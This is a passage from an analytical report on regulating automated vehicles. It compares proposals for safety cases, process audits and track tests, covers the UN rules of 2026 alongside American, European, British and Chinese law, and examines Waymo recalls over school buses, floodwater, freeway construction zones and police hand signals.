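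Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, had criticised a similar arrangement in the House three weeks earlier. The draft bill before him would let companies keep their safety cases to themselves unless federal officials demanded them (Brooks, 2026). He compared these safety cases to a quiz that manufacturers "write themselves, grade themselves, and never have to turn in". Worse, in his view, having a safety case would shield a company from state and local rules even though no federal safety rule had replaced them. Passengers might also have to take their claims to private arbitration, where the evidence and the outcome usually stay secret.

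Brooks calls reliance on voluntary standards "a fool's errand" because a company can ignore them whenever it likes, and he wants mandatory performance standards with independent review. His objection therefore counts much more against Farrah's plan than against Koopman's, which includes public reporting of crashes, mileage and hard braking.

The mistakes that outsiders can find in SMIRK's published safety case suggest that Brooks has the better argument on disclosure. A regulator can protect companies' legitimate secrets, such as a network's design, and still publish how often the network failed to detect children in tests. A bill that Brooks supports would require companies to report their mileage, injuries and unplanned stops, according to the office of its sponsor, Rep. Kevin Mullin.

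The table compares what each of them would have the law do.

| Who | What companies would have to do | Who would check |
|---|---|---|
| Koopman | Conform to named industry standards and report incidents | The company certifies itself, with independent assessment and government oversight |
| Cummings | Stay within operating limits set by agencies | Agencies with their own experts, through permits |
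| Shladover | Run an audited safety management system and submit a safety case | A state or federal regulator, before the cars go into service |
| Farrah | Write a safety case and supply it on request | The company, with NHTSA able to investigate |
| Brooks | Meet government performance standards and report incidents | An independent reviewer |

Shladover's proposal is the strictest about timing. He thinks there is too little data yet for precise performance rules, so he wants regulators to approve the safety reasoning before the cars carry passengers. Truck drivers have made a similar complaint about safety cases that companies write themselves. In a letter quoted by The Trucker, the head of an association of owner-operators objected to allowing 80,000-pound driverless trucks on the basis of "unverified assertions" from companies that profit from them. His members have an obvious interest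 in keeping such trucks off the road, but an independent assessor would address the objection whatever their motive.

Binding rules may also protect large companies from small ones. Reason's *Driverless Cars* (2026) points out that Waymo, Tesla, Aurora and Uber all backed this year's House bill, and argues that subjective standards favour firms with large regulatory teams. Aurora, which develops driverless lorries, sees the same effect as a benefit, writing that good safety policy "ensures new entrants meet high standards". Koopman would say that new companies should have to meet such standards because their cars can hurt people as badly as anyone else's. He also denies that rules slow innovation. Mercedes-Benz launched its Level 3 system in Europe before America, which he attributes to a regulation that specified in advance what the company had to show. Still, a fixed assessment cost is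 a far greater burden for a firm with 20 cars than for one with 4,000, and a legislature could reasonably subsidise that cost.

### Objections specific to learned components

Most of these objections would also apply to a standard for door locks. Companies would still help to write it, buyers would still pay for it, and it would still become outdated. The public would find a secret file on door locks just as hard to check. Three other objections are much stronger when the standard governs a trained network.

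Conformity to a safety standard is less clearly defined for a neural network than for a brake controller. If the law requires a brake controller to meet ASIL D, the limit on dangerous hardware failures is the same for every manufacturer. Nobody can write a complete specification of a pedestrian, so the standards for learned components let each company choose its own error limits and justify them. A law that required conformity would hold the company to a limit it chose itself. Koopman concedes part of this when he writes that ISO 26262 applies to the parts of the car that are not based on machine learning. A regulator could make conformity more definite by setting a few limits itself, such as how often a network may miss a child or a wheelchair user.

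Outside tests are also less informative for learned components. Cummings notes that a self-driving car may behave quite differently on the same stretch of road at different times of day, possibly because the sun is at a different angle. A detector that finds a test dummy at noon may therefore miss it at five o'clock, whereas a mechanical brake that works at noon will almost certainly still work then. If the regulator publishes the exact test, a company can also train its network on that dummy in those clothes. Changing the clothes without notice would help, but manufacturers would lose some of the certainty that Morrison has promised them.

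Finally, companies change their networks so often that a single approval would soon be out of date. Smith told the Senate that a company must keep questioning and updating its safety case. An assessor who spends three months on one version of a perception network may finish after the company has replaced it. Assessing every release would be slow and expensive, and could delay an urgent correction like Zoox's update for smoke. The law could instead have assessors audit a company's process once a year, and let the company release software between audits if it reruns its tests and publishes any result that got worse.

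## Process rules and performance tests in law

A process rule governs how a company develops a car. It might require the company to look for gaps in its training data or to repeat its tests after every retraining. A performance test applies to the finished car, which might have to stop for a dummy on an unlit road. If a legislature made ISO 26262 or UL 4600 binding, most of their clauses would be process rules. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted worldwide rules for automated driving that consist mainly of process requirements. The United States voted for them, although American law makes it hard for NHTSA to put such requirements into a federal standard.

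### What audits and track tests can find

An auditor can examine every stage of a network's development but depends on the company's records. A tester can observe the car without those records, but learns only how it behaves under the test conditions. The table compares the two methods on some typical weaknesses of a learned component.

| Weakness | Audit of the process | Test of the finished car |
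|---|---|---|
| No training images of people in reflective strips | Detectable if the auditor asks what the people in the images wore | Detectable if the dummy wears strips |
| An update that makes the network miss more wheelchair users | Detectable if the company has to record results for each group | Detectable only if someone tests the new version with a wheelchair |
| Training that concentrated on the official test dummy | Detectable if the auditor looks through the images | Hidden, because the car passes |
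| A poor detector from a team that followed every step | Probably hidden | Detectable if it performs poorly in the test conditions |

The developers of SMIRK, the simulated braking system, produced a document for every stage, so an auditor who only checked that the documents existed would have found nothing wrong. A test using a figure in work clothes might have revealed the detector's trouble with the road worker, but one using a figure in a business suit would not have.

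Track tests also involve few runs. A car that fails to stop for a dummy in 5 per cent of approaches will pass all of five runs 77 per cent of the time (0.95⁵). To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, a tester needs 299 successful runs in a row, and has to repeat them for each outfit and level of light. Strict pass marks can also fail good cars. If the law required a perfect score in 20 runs, a car that stops 99 times in 100 would fail 18 per cent of the time. Brakes vary much less from one run to the next, so a few runs are usually enough to test them.

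A further problem is that companies can train a network for a published test. Suppose a regulator announced that it would use one adult dummy in black trousers, crossing at walking pace in front of a car travelling at 25 miles per hour. A company could add thousands of pictures of that dummy to its training set and raise its detection rate for the dummy from 96 to 99.9 per cent, without detecting any more real people. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that recognised an emissions test and cut the pollution from its diesel cars only then, but a perception network could become better at the test than at real driving without anyone intending it, because the company's own tests copied the official one. The network might learn to detect the dummy by the moving platform under its feet.

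A regulator can reduce this problem by publishing a range of conditions and choosing tests from it without notice. Six outfits, four postures, three levels of light, five speeds and two crossing directions give 720 combinations. The company would have to prepare for all of them even if the regulator ran only 20, and could check its car against the list beforehand. But the company could still train on those six outfits, and the list would omit any clothing the regulator had not considered. An auditor would then be more useful than another track test, because they can ask how the company chose the rest of its training images.

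### The UN rules of June 2026

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) is the UN body in which governments agree on technical rules for vehicles. On 24 June 2026 it adopted two parallel rules for Levels 3 to 5, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. Before the vote, Japan's representative explained that both drafts depended more on a safety management system, a safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods with pass marks, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs is a website that collects and summarises the forum's documents.

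The company must run a safety management system throughout the car's life, from development to use on the road. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, adds that the company and outsiders must audit the system periodically. For a perception network, a good audit would trace a known weakness, such as poor detection in smoke, from the engineer who reported it to the manager who decided whether to release the software.

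Audits of this kind can easily become checks on paperwork. Governments are preparing guidance to help authorities interpret the rules, and an early draft expected companies to actively develop and maintain their staff's competence. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a July 2026 proposal would delete that sentence and refer to "the existence and maintenance" of training plans. An inspector can more easily check that a training plan exists than that staff are competent, but competence affects safety far more.

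The company must also submit a safety case showing that the ADS presents no unreasonable risk and is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver" (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*). The rules do not specify this driver's reaction time or crash rate. Under another July proposal for the guidance, each manufacturer would explain how it defined the driver. It could use crash data, a model of how a good driver behaves, or both, and authorities would not presume any approach was better.

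The choice of model driver can decide whether a car passes. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour, and every car brakes at 7 metres per second squared. A driver who takes 0.75 seconds to start braking stops in 24 metres, while one who takes 1.5 seconds hits her at 29 kilometres per hour. An automated car that needs 32 metres to stop hits her at 19 kilometres per hour. It is safer than the slower driver and more dangerous than the quicker one, and an assessor might find either model reasonable. Governments have agreed on such numbers for a narrower task. UN Regulation No. 157, an earlier rule for automated lane keeping, includes guidance with a model driver who starts to brake 0.75 seconds after recognising a risk.

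Consumer Reports (2026), the American product-testing organisation, told NHTSA in February that comparison with a hypothetical driver is a sound general concept but is "insufficient without objective evaluation criteria". It also warned that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" under American self-certification. The criticism of the benchmark is fair, although any single number would also be arbitrary in borderline cases. A regulator could publish a default definition of the hypothetical driver and let companies argue for a different one.

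### Testing and reporting under the UN rules

Companies have to support the safety case with simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, and show that each test environment is credible. For simulators, they have to compare simulated results with real ones. A team could drive towards a dummy on a track 50 times, repeat the approaches in simulation, and compare the distances at which the network first detected the dummy. If the simulated figures have sharper outlines than real people, the network will detect them too early and the simulated results will look too good.

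GlobalAutoRegs summarises several proposals for the guidance that would affect how companies test perception. Companies could measure how well their tests cover the ODD by operating environment, driving ability, type of scenario and traffic rules, with a footnote that none of these is enough alone. Other road users in the tests should represent a broad range of real behaviour and characteristics. An assessor could cite that wording to ask for tests with children, wheelchair users and people in reflective clothing, though it does not list them.

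The authority can also run its own confirmatory tests. Under the proposed guidance, the assessor may choose scenarios inside, at the edge of or outside the ODD after reading the company's safety claims, and may run them in simulation. This makes it hard for a company to tune its network to the tests, but it also means that two authorities may test the same car differently. Under UN Regulation No. 185, one country's approval is valid in others, so companies have a reason to apply to the authority they expect to be the most lenient.

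After approval, companies must report critical events promptly, send follow-up reports within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year. Sandhu and colleagues list collisions, emergency manoeuvres and driving outside the ODD among the reportable events. A report that a car kept driving in fog too thick for its ODD could reveal a perception failure before anyone was hurt. NHTSA's current order requires companies to report only crashes. Consumer Reports wants American reports to also include departures from the ODD and the miles driven under automation.

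The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents state licensing agencies, praised the draft rules for "performance-based requirements rather than prescriptive design standards" in its comments to NHTSA (AAMVA (2026)). Sidley wrote that the draft does not rely on explicit performance metrics. Both descriptions are right because the rules require a result, such as avoiding collisions, without specifying sensors or software, but leave the company to propose the measurements that would show it has achieved that result.

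GlobalAutoRegs reports that in September 2026 Britain circulated a paper identifying requirements in UN Regulation No. 185 that have no assessment provisions, and assessment provisions that match no requirement. Where a requirement has no assessment provision, an authority would have to invent its own check or accept the company's word.

The definitions also need work. In May, an expert from the campaign group Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition of "other road user". The draft already described animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, but some experts asked whether the change would require cars to respond to insects. The experts postponed the decision. Like labelling instructions, the definition will partly determine which animals a detector has to find.

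### Industry standards and AI in the UN rules

Industry standards appear in the proposed guidance to the UN rules, which explains the rules without adding obligations. Sandhu and colleagues do not list conformity to any ISO standard among the rules' key requirements. The guidance's section on a company's safety policy refers to GB/T 34590 and GB/T 43267, the Chinese national versions of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Another proposal recommends documents by SAE and the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium on measuring driving performance. ISO/IEC 17025, a standard for testing laboratories, would be relevant evidence of a laboratory's quality, but the laboratory would not need accreditation under it.

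A company that follows ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 should therefore have much of the evidence that an authority expects, but conformity does not guarantee approval. Koopman's plan would instead name the standards in law. Leaving them out of the law spares governments from amending it for each new edition, but gives an authority less to rely on when it rejects a weak safety case. The guidance is unfinished, and WP.29 may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

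The rules apply to learned and hand-written software alike, with one main restriction on AI. Sandhu and colleagues explain that the rules assume a car will not change its own driving by learning while in use. The version on the road therefore remains the one an authority assessed until the company installs an update. WP.29 had already recommended in 2024 that AI updates not significantly change a certified function without recertification, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024).

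Governments have not settled how much checking an update needs. One document in the forum's work on AI, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats every retrained network as a new version that needs fresh validation, verification and assessment. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed an audited "AI management system" instead. Companies would control their data, training, testing and changes through a process in line with ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/IEC 42001, the general standard for managing AI. The proposal's stated advantages include avoiding special tests for AI products and new approval for each model update.

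The Dutch plan would let companies release urgent corrections quickly. But an authority that approved only the process might never see a retrained network's test results unless companies had to submit them with each update.

In early October, according to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan told the forum's working group on automated driving systems that using a single end-to-end network makes it harder to see how a car reached a decision, reproduce a failure and find the root cause of a crash. These difficulties could conflict with another proposal for the guidance, which would require a company to analyse the root cause of any crash during its approval tests and, if the ADS contributed, show that it had dealt with the cause. With an end-to-end network, a company may be able to honestly report only that it retrained the network and that the car no longer crashed in the same situation.

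Japan proposes first to identify the issues, then to discuss whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and only then to draft amendments. The group responsible for amendments was due to hold its first meeting in The Hague on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts. It will also consider whether a supplier could get an ADS approved separately from the car. That would spare a company such as Wayve from repeating the whole assessment for every carmaker, but a British paper warned that it could leave legal responsibility unclear and let one company withhold information from the other.

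### How the two rules bind different countries

The UN needed two rules because countries belong to different treaties. The 1958 Agreement serves countries with type approval, while the 1998 Agreement also includes countries that do not recognise one another's approvals.

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | GTR No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Important members | European Union, Japan, South Korea, United Kingdom | United States, Canada, China |
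| Effect on a member | Binding unless the member objects or chooses not to apply it | The member starts work on national rules and may adopt all or part |
| Approvals | Members recognise each other's | No mutual recognition |
| Position in early December 2026 | Members can still object | Established, but companies have no duties until national law creates them |

UN Regulation No. 185 will take effect in late January 2027 unless more than a fifth of members object. The treaty notice, which the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, gives them six months to do so. News reports gave the impression that both rules would take effect within weeks, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an estimate of roughly one month. Such regulations are legally binding, as Sandhu and colleagues say, for members that accept them, but the notice also lets a single country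 decline to apply this one while the others go ahead.

Membership of the 1998 Agreement creates a weaker duty. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each member is expected to begin incorporating all or part of the text into national law, or to send WP.29 a written explanation if it concludes that it cannot. Transport Canada's *United Nations Global Technical Regulation for automated driving systems* describes the duty more strongly, saying that the government must write national rules containing at least part of the GTR. Neither the United States nor Canada has to make safety cases compulsory by a particular date.

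### "Objective terms" in American law

The American vehicle safety statute, first passed in 1966, allows NHTSA to set a federal standard only if it is practicable, meets a need for safety and is stated in "objective terms". NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) adds that test procedures must also be objective and must let a manufacturer make sure that its vehicle complies. Objectivity suits self-certification because a manufacturer that declares its own compliance needs to know what counts as compliance.

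In *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* (1972), a case about automatic crash protection, a federal appeals court interpreted the statutory requirement that safety standards be stated in "objective terms." It held that a test must be able to give identical results under identical conditions, and that compliance must depend on instrument readings instead of people's opinions. The court sent the rule back to NHTSA because the agency had not specified the crash dummy precisely enough, including how far its neck could bend.

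A safety case does not fit this test well because its conclusion depends on an assessor's opinion of the remaining risk. NHTSA could write an objective rule requiring a company to have a safety case with certain items, but a poorly argued safety case could satisfy it. The statute also defines a standard as a minimum for the performance of a vehicle or its equipment, so a court might decide that a rule about a company's engineering process is not a vehicle safety standard.

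Performance tests of perception are much easier to fit within the statute. In 2024 NHTSA issued a rule on automatic emergency braking that includes tests with pedestrian dummies by day and in the dark. These tests are still harder to repeat exactly than tests involving a crash dummy's neck, because two drives along the same track never produce exactly the same pixels. If the confidence score the system assigns to the dummy is close to the threshold, a slight change in the light could decide whether the car detects it. A regulator can limit this variation by specifying the street lighting, the fabric and the dummy's path, but each detail it fixes also makes the test easier to train for. The range of 720 combinations would be a reasonable compromise, since every combination would be precisely defined and known to manufacturers.

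### Attempts to bring in process rules

NHTSA has looked for a way around the problem at least twice. In a December 2020 notice, the agency divided automated driving into sensing, perception, planning and control, and considered how it might use ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and UL 4600 to oversee them. It asked the public which possible approaches it had legal authority to adopt, and whether guidance might work better than regulation. Authority mattered because all three standards consist largely of process requirements.

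In January 2025 the agency proposed a voluntary programme called AV STEP. Companies that joined would have submitted data and had independent assessors examine their safety cases and safety management systems. The proposal had separate tracks for vehicles that needed a person ready to take over and vehicles that did not. Because these requirements were conditions for joining a voluntary programme, they did not have to meet the statute's test for a federal standard. But a careless company could have avoided them by not joining, unless it needed an exemption that the programme offered. The agency's 2026 account of its automated vehicle work since April 2025 does not mention AV STEP.

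Exemptions remain NHTSA's clearest way to impose process conditions. A manufacturer that wants to sell or commercially operate a car without a steering wheel may need an exemption from existing standards, which the statute lets NHTSA grant on terms it considers appropriate. NHTSA used to set those terms once for the life of the vehicles. Since June 2025 it has planned to issue an operational authorisation with each exemption and revise it as the software and operational design domain change. An authorisation could, for example, restrict the cars to clear weather until the company showed that they could detect pedestrians in smoke.

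This suits a learned component far better than permanent terms, but it covers few cars. The statute limits most such exemptions to 2,500 vehicles a year per manufacturer. Robotaxis that keep their steering wheels and pedals, as most have so far, can usually meet the existing standards without an exemption. The law therefore gives NHTSA more control over a car with an unusual cabin than over a conventional car with the same perception network.

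Congress could avoid the "objective terms" condition by writing a duty into the statute itself, outside the system of federal standards. The *SELF DRIVE Act* (2026), a House bill numbered H.R. 7390, would require companies to have a safety case, but it had not become law by early December 2026. NHTSA would still need grounds for rejecting a bad safety case. Without an independent assessor or published criteria, a company could argue that its judgement was as good as the agency's.

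### NHTSA's planned performance tests

In March 2026 NHTSA announced that it had begun work on performance requirements for automated driving, which it expects to lead to one or more federal standards. The federal rulemaking agenda lists the project under the number 2127-AM99 and refers to tests of behavioural competencies, meaning driving abilities such as stopping for a school bus. The first step is usually an advance notice, which asks for comments before the agency proposes a rule. By the end of July NHTSA had published proposals to adapt five existing standards to cars without manual controls, covering equipment such as windscreen wipers and the gear display. Its notice of 31 July mentions no advance notice on driving performance, so the tests were still at an early stage.

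In September 2026 the U.S. Department of Transportation, which oversees NHTSA, published *America Leads*, a national strategy covering work on automated vehicles through fiscal year 2030. A performance standard could easily take much of that period, because NHTSA has to choose which abilities to test, design repeatable tests, propose a rule, answer comments and give manufacturers time to comply.

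The agency is also updating its voluntary guidance. It told the UN group in October that possible chapters include safety management systems, safety cases, behavioural competencies, verification and remote assistance. Comments on the topics are due to close on 31 July 2027. If these plans hold, the United States will put measurable driving abilities into binding standards and leave much of the GTR's process material to guidance that companies may ignore. The 1998 Agreement allows members to adopt only part of a GTR, but the part omitted here would include the requirements best able to reveal gaps in training data.

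A binding vision test would be popular. In a December 2024 survey by Consumer Reports, 59 per cent of American adults strongly supported requiring automated cars to detect and respond to people and objects as well as a human driver does, and another 20 per cent somewhat supported it. Most of the difficulty in designing such a test is in choosing the objects, the weather and the pass mark, which the respondents did not have to do.

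### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union combines process rules with tests before a car is sold. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the procedure for approving the automated driving system of a fully automated vehicle, and its current consolidated text dates from 24 March 2026. Authorities audit the company's safety management system, examine its safety argument and test the vehicle. As first adopted, the regulation applied to vehicles made in small series, which for passenger cars means up to 1,500 of each type a year.

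The 2022 text also gives an example of an acceptance criterion, one death per 10 million hours of operation, though companies may use another measure if they can justify it. At an average of 40 kilometres per hour, that is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, well below the American rate of 1.02. A company would need about 30 million hours without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that it meets this criterion, so the criterion can guide a safety case but cannot serve as a test before approval. Sandhu and colleagues expect the EU to add UN Regulation No. 185 to its approval system soon.

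The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to cars only indirectly. It sets strict requirements for high-risk AI, including that training data be relevant and sufficiently representative, but it exempts systems covered by vehicle approval law from most of them. Instead, the Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules on AI safety components. Carmakers therefore do not have to satisfy two separate approval systems, but the requirement for representative data will bind them only if the Commission writes it into vehicle law.

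Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a performance test. A vehicle qualifies as self-driving only if it can drive itself safely and legally, and ministers must publish a statement of safety principles to help authorities judge this. The principles must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for roads to be safer overall. The second aim matters because a car could match a careful driver in ordinary traffic and still make the roads more dangerous by blocking ambulances.

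The Act also gives safety cases more force than they have in America. A company must be legally responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives, and it can be prosecuted for giving false safety information or withholding it. Prosecutors could find it easier to prove that a company hid a test result than that its detector was unreasonably poor. In 2025 the government set a target of having the whole system in operation in the second half of 2027, so it is not yet clear how strictly Britain will apply the safety principles.

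China marks its mandatory national standards GB and its recommended ones GB/T. Its versions of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are recommended. China's representative told a UN meeting in January 2026 that the country's automated driving regulation builds on the draft GTR and adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The United States, under its present statute, may have to adopt only part of the draft GTR.

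## Defects and remedies after release

Testing before release will always miss some failures. Once a car is on American roads, NHTSA's strongest tool against these failures is the recall. Congress designed recalls for parts such as wheels and brakes, which a mechanic can inspect and replace. With learned software, NHTSA and the company have to work out what the defect is and how to show that an update has removed it.

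### What counts as a defect

Under American law, a car can have a defect without a broken part. In a 1975 case about collapsing truck wheels, a federal appeals court held that a vehicle is defective if it is subject to a significant number of failures in normal use. Far fewer than half of the vehicles need to fail, and the threshold depends partly on how much the part matters to safety. NHTSA can therefore treat a repeated driving error as a defect without finding the faulty code or deciding whether the error was a malfunction or a functional insufficiency.

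It matters more whether the defect is described as a cause or a behaviour. If a company describes its defect as software that gives too much priority to keeping out of other vehicles' way, it can show that it has fixed the defect by changing that priority. But if NHTSA describes the defect as cars driving past stopped school buses, several causes could be responsible, and removing one may reduce the violations without ending them.

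### Crash reports, investigations and recalls

A standing order requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving. After a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later. But the order does not cover a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone, so NHTSA may learn of it only from a video, a traffic ticket or a complaint.

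If an event concerns NHTSA, its Office of Defects Investigation can open a preliminary evaluation and send the company questions. The agency's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo about school buses, requested video from at least 30 seconds before each possible violation to 30 seconds after, along with the car's planned paths and its predictions for other road users. It also requested every relevant design change since March 2020 and the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. A company that doesn't answer risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

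Companies start most recalls themselves, though often after NHTSA starts asking questions. The company files a report that gives the number of vehicles, describes the defect and the remedy, and includes a chronology. NHTSA does not approve the remedy in advance, but it can require one. Waymo had no permanent fix when it recalled cars that might drive into floodwater, and NHTSA told the company to describe the remedy in an amended report. If failures continue after a remedy, NHTSA can open a recall query to examine whether the remedy was adequate, which can lead to a new or wider recall.

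### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta approached from a side street a school bus that had stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car stopped, then drove across the front of the bus and down its other side while students were getting off. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were covering about 2 million miles a week, so the agency thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

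Austin's school district had documented 19 violations by late November. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were arriving at or leaving school. On 24 November, NHTSA emailed Waymo to ask whether the company would do so and whether it had a software fix (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

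Waymo filed a recall on 10 December, covering 3,067 vehicles according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars are designed to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles, which had not caused the problem before a software release dated 20 August. That release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus could determine that it was blocking the bus, or another priority vehicle, and drive on.

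In the first known case, on 22 September, a Waymo car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then continued. In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. A safety committee decided on 30 October not to wait for the next regular release, and Waymo installed a correction between 5 and 17 November. The corrected software no longer prioritises getting out of the way over staying still for a school bus. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the behaviour and reported no collisions.

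This is the clearest public example of a regression, in which an update breaks something that used to work. Perception was probably not the main problem, because the cars slowed or stopped for the buses. The error came from combining a changed prediction method with an existing planning priority. Waymo did not specify whether either was learned, though prediction in its cars generally is. The new predictions may have been more accurate on average, in which case the update would have scored better than the old version on a test of prediction alone.

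### Violations after the update

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. The Austin district told NHTSA about five more violations in November. Some of those cars may still have been waiting for the update, which took 12 days to install, but the delay cannot explain the later violations. Austin officials knew of at least three after 17 November, according to The Washington Times (2025), and the district had documented 23 in total by late January, according to Education Week (2026).

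At least one of the later violations had a different immediate cause. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children on the morning of 12 January. The car sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An employee in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, so a claim that Waymo's cars are better than human drivers could be true even if the cars commit many violations.

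The priority that Waymo corrected in November apparently did not contribute to this violation. The car's software had low confidence in its reading of the signals, and the safeguard for that uncertainty was a remote employee, who gave the wrong answer. A remedy would have to change what the remote employee sees, how Waymo trains its staff, or whether one answer can override flashing red lights. Keeping the cars away from schools at those hours, as the district had asked, would have prevented this violation and probably most of the others, whatever their causes.

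On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its investigation and opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports, quoting the agency's notice, that "a majority" of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after 17 November 2025. The total number of incidents is confidential. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA will assess the remedy and look for the causes of the later incidents. The agency has not concluded that the remedy failed.

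Most of the incidents came after the update, so the violations continued, but the update may still have reduced their rate. Suppose NHTSA counted 10 incidents in the nine weeks before the update was complete and 15 afterwards. At 2 million miles a week, the earlier rate was 0.56 incidents per million miles. If the 15 later incidents were spread over 36 school weeks at 3 million miles a week, the rate fell to 0.14, a drop of three-quarters. If they all happened within eight school weeks at 2.5 million miles a week, the rate rose to 0.75.

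Waymo replied to the query that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. This is encouraging and may mean that changes made after November helped, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. The number of citations is also probably lower than the number of violations, because a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records and reports it. In its filing, Waymo linked only 12 citations to the behaviour, while Austin alone had documented 19 violations by about the same time.

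### Floods, closed lanes and police signals

Waymo had recalled software for driving errors before. In May 2025 it filed a recall of 1,212 vehicles over collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers software older than a release of 7 November 2024, about six months before the filing. The table lists the recalls since that filing. The November 2026 vehicle count comes from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), and the other counts come from Waymo's filings.

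| Filed | Vehicles | Behaviour | Cause given publicly | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Driving on past stopped school buses | Changed prediction method and a planning priority | Software update |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowing but not stopping for floodwater on faster roads | None, but the car had detected the water | Limits on where and when cars drive, until Waymo has a permanent remedy |
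| June 2026 | 3,871 | Driving at speed into freeway construction zones | Wrong priorities, failure to recognise the zone, or both | Software update and operating changes |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entering closed freeway lanes | None | No freeway driving while Waymo develops a remedy |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Not staying stopped for police hand signals | None | Software update |

The flood recall began with an incident on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo met deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and carried on at reduced speed. Waymo changed its maps and weather rules the same day to keep cars away from such roads. Zoox similarly kept its cars away from active fires before it had new software for smoke. Operating limits like these work even if nobody yet understands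 the error, provided the company can tell when and where the hazard is likely.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers two groups of events on freeways. In Phoenix, six cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones on 11 and 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving, made operational changes and lifted the restriction. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and in June began installing software meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority than other freeway hazards, and slow the car if it might be in one. According to the filing, cars first returned to freeways on 25 June. Hubbard dates the gradual resumption to the end of July, perhaps because the earlier driving carried no paying passengers.

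The June update did not end the problem either. Rivers reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because of the workers and equipment in construction zones. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, an entry in a register of AI incidents, reports that one car had tried to get past a Highway Patrol vehicle that was deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo soon stopped freeway trips nationwide. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo announced both recalls on 20 November. One press account gave the number of vehicles as 3,871, but that figure comes from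 June's filing and is probably out of date.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents and, according to Rivers, puts its rate of serious crashes 95 per cent below that of human drivers. California's decision is consistent with that record, because incidents without a collision don't affect the injury record, and a single collision with a road crew at freeway speed could kill several people. The IIHS study, which is the strongest independent evidence for Waymo's safety, also excluded freeways, the roads in dispute.

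Waymo's recall over police hand signals came four months after NHTSA's 8 July letter to developers about emergency scenes. The letter did not recall any vehicles, but in it NHTSA denied that such scenes are rare, which makes it harder for a company to argue later that it could not have foreseen an officer directing traffic. Waymo had already installed a correction for hand signals when it filed the recall. Its June update was also meant to improve the cars' response to emergency vehicles in construction zones.

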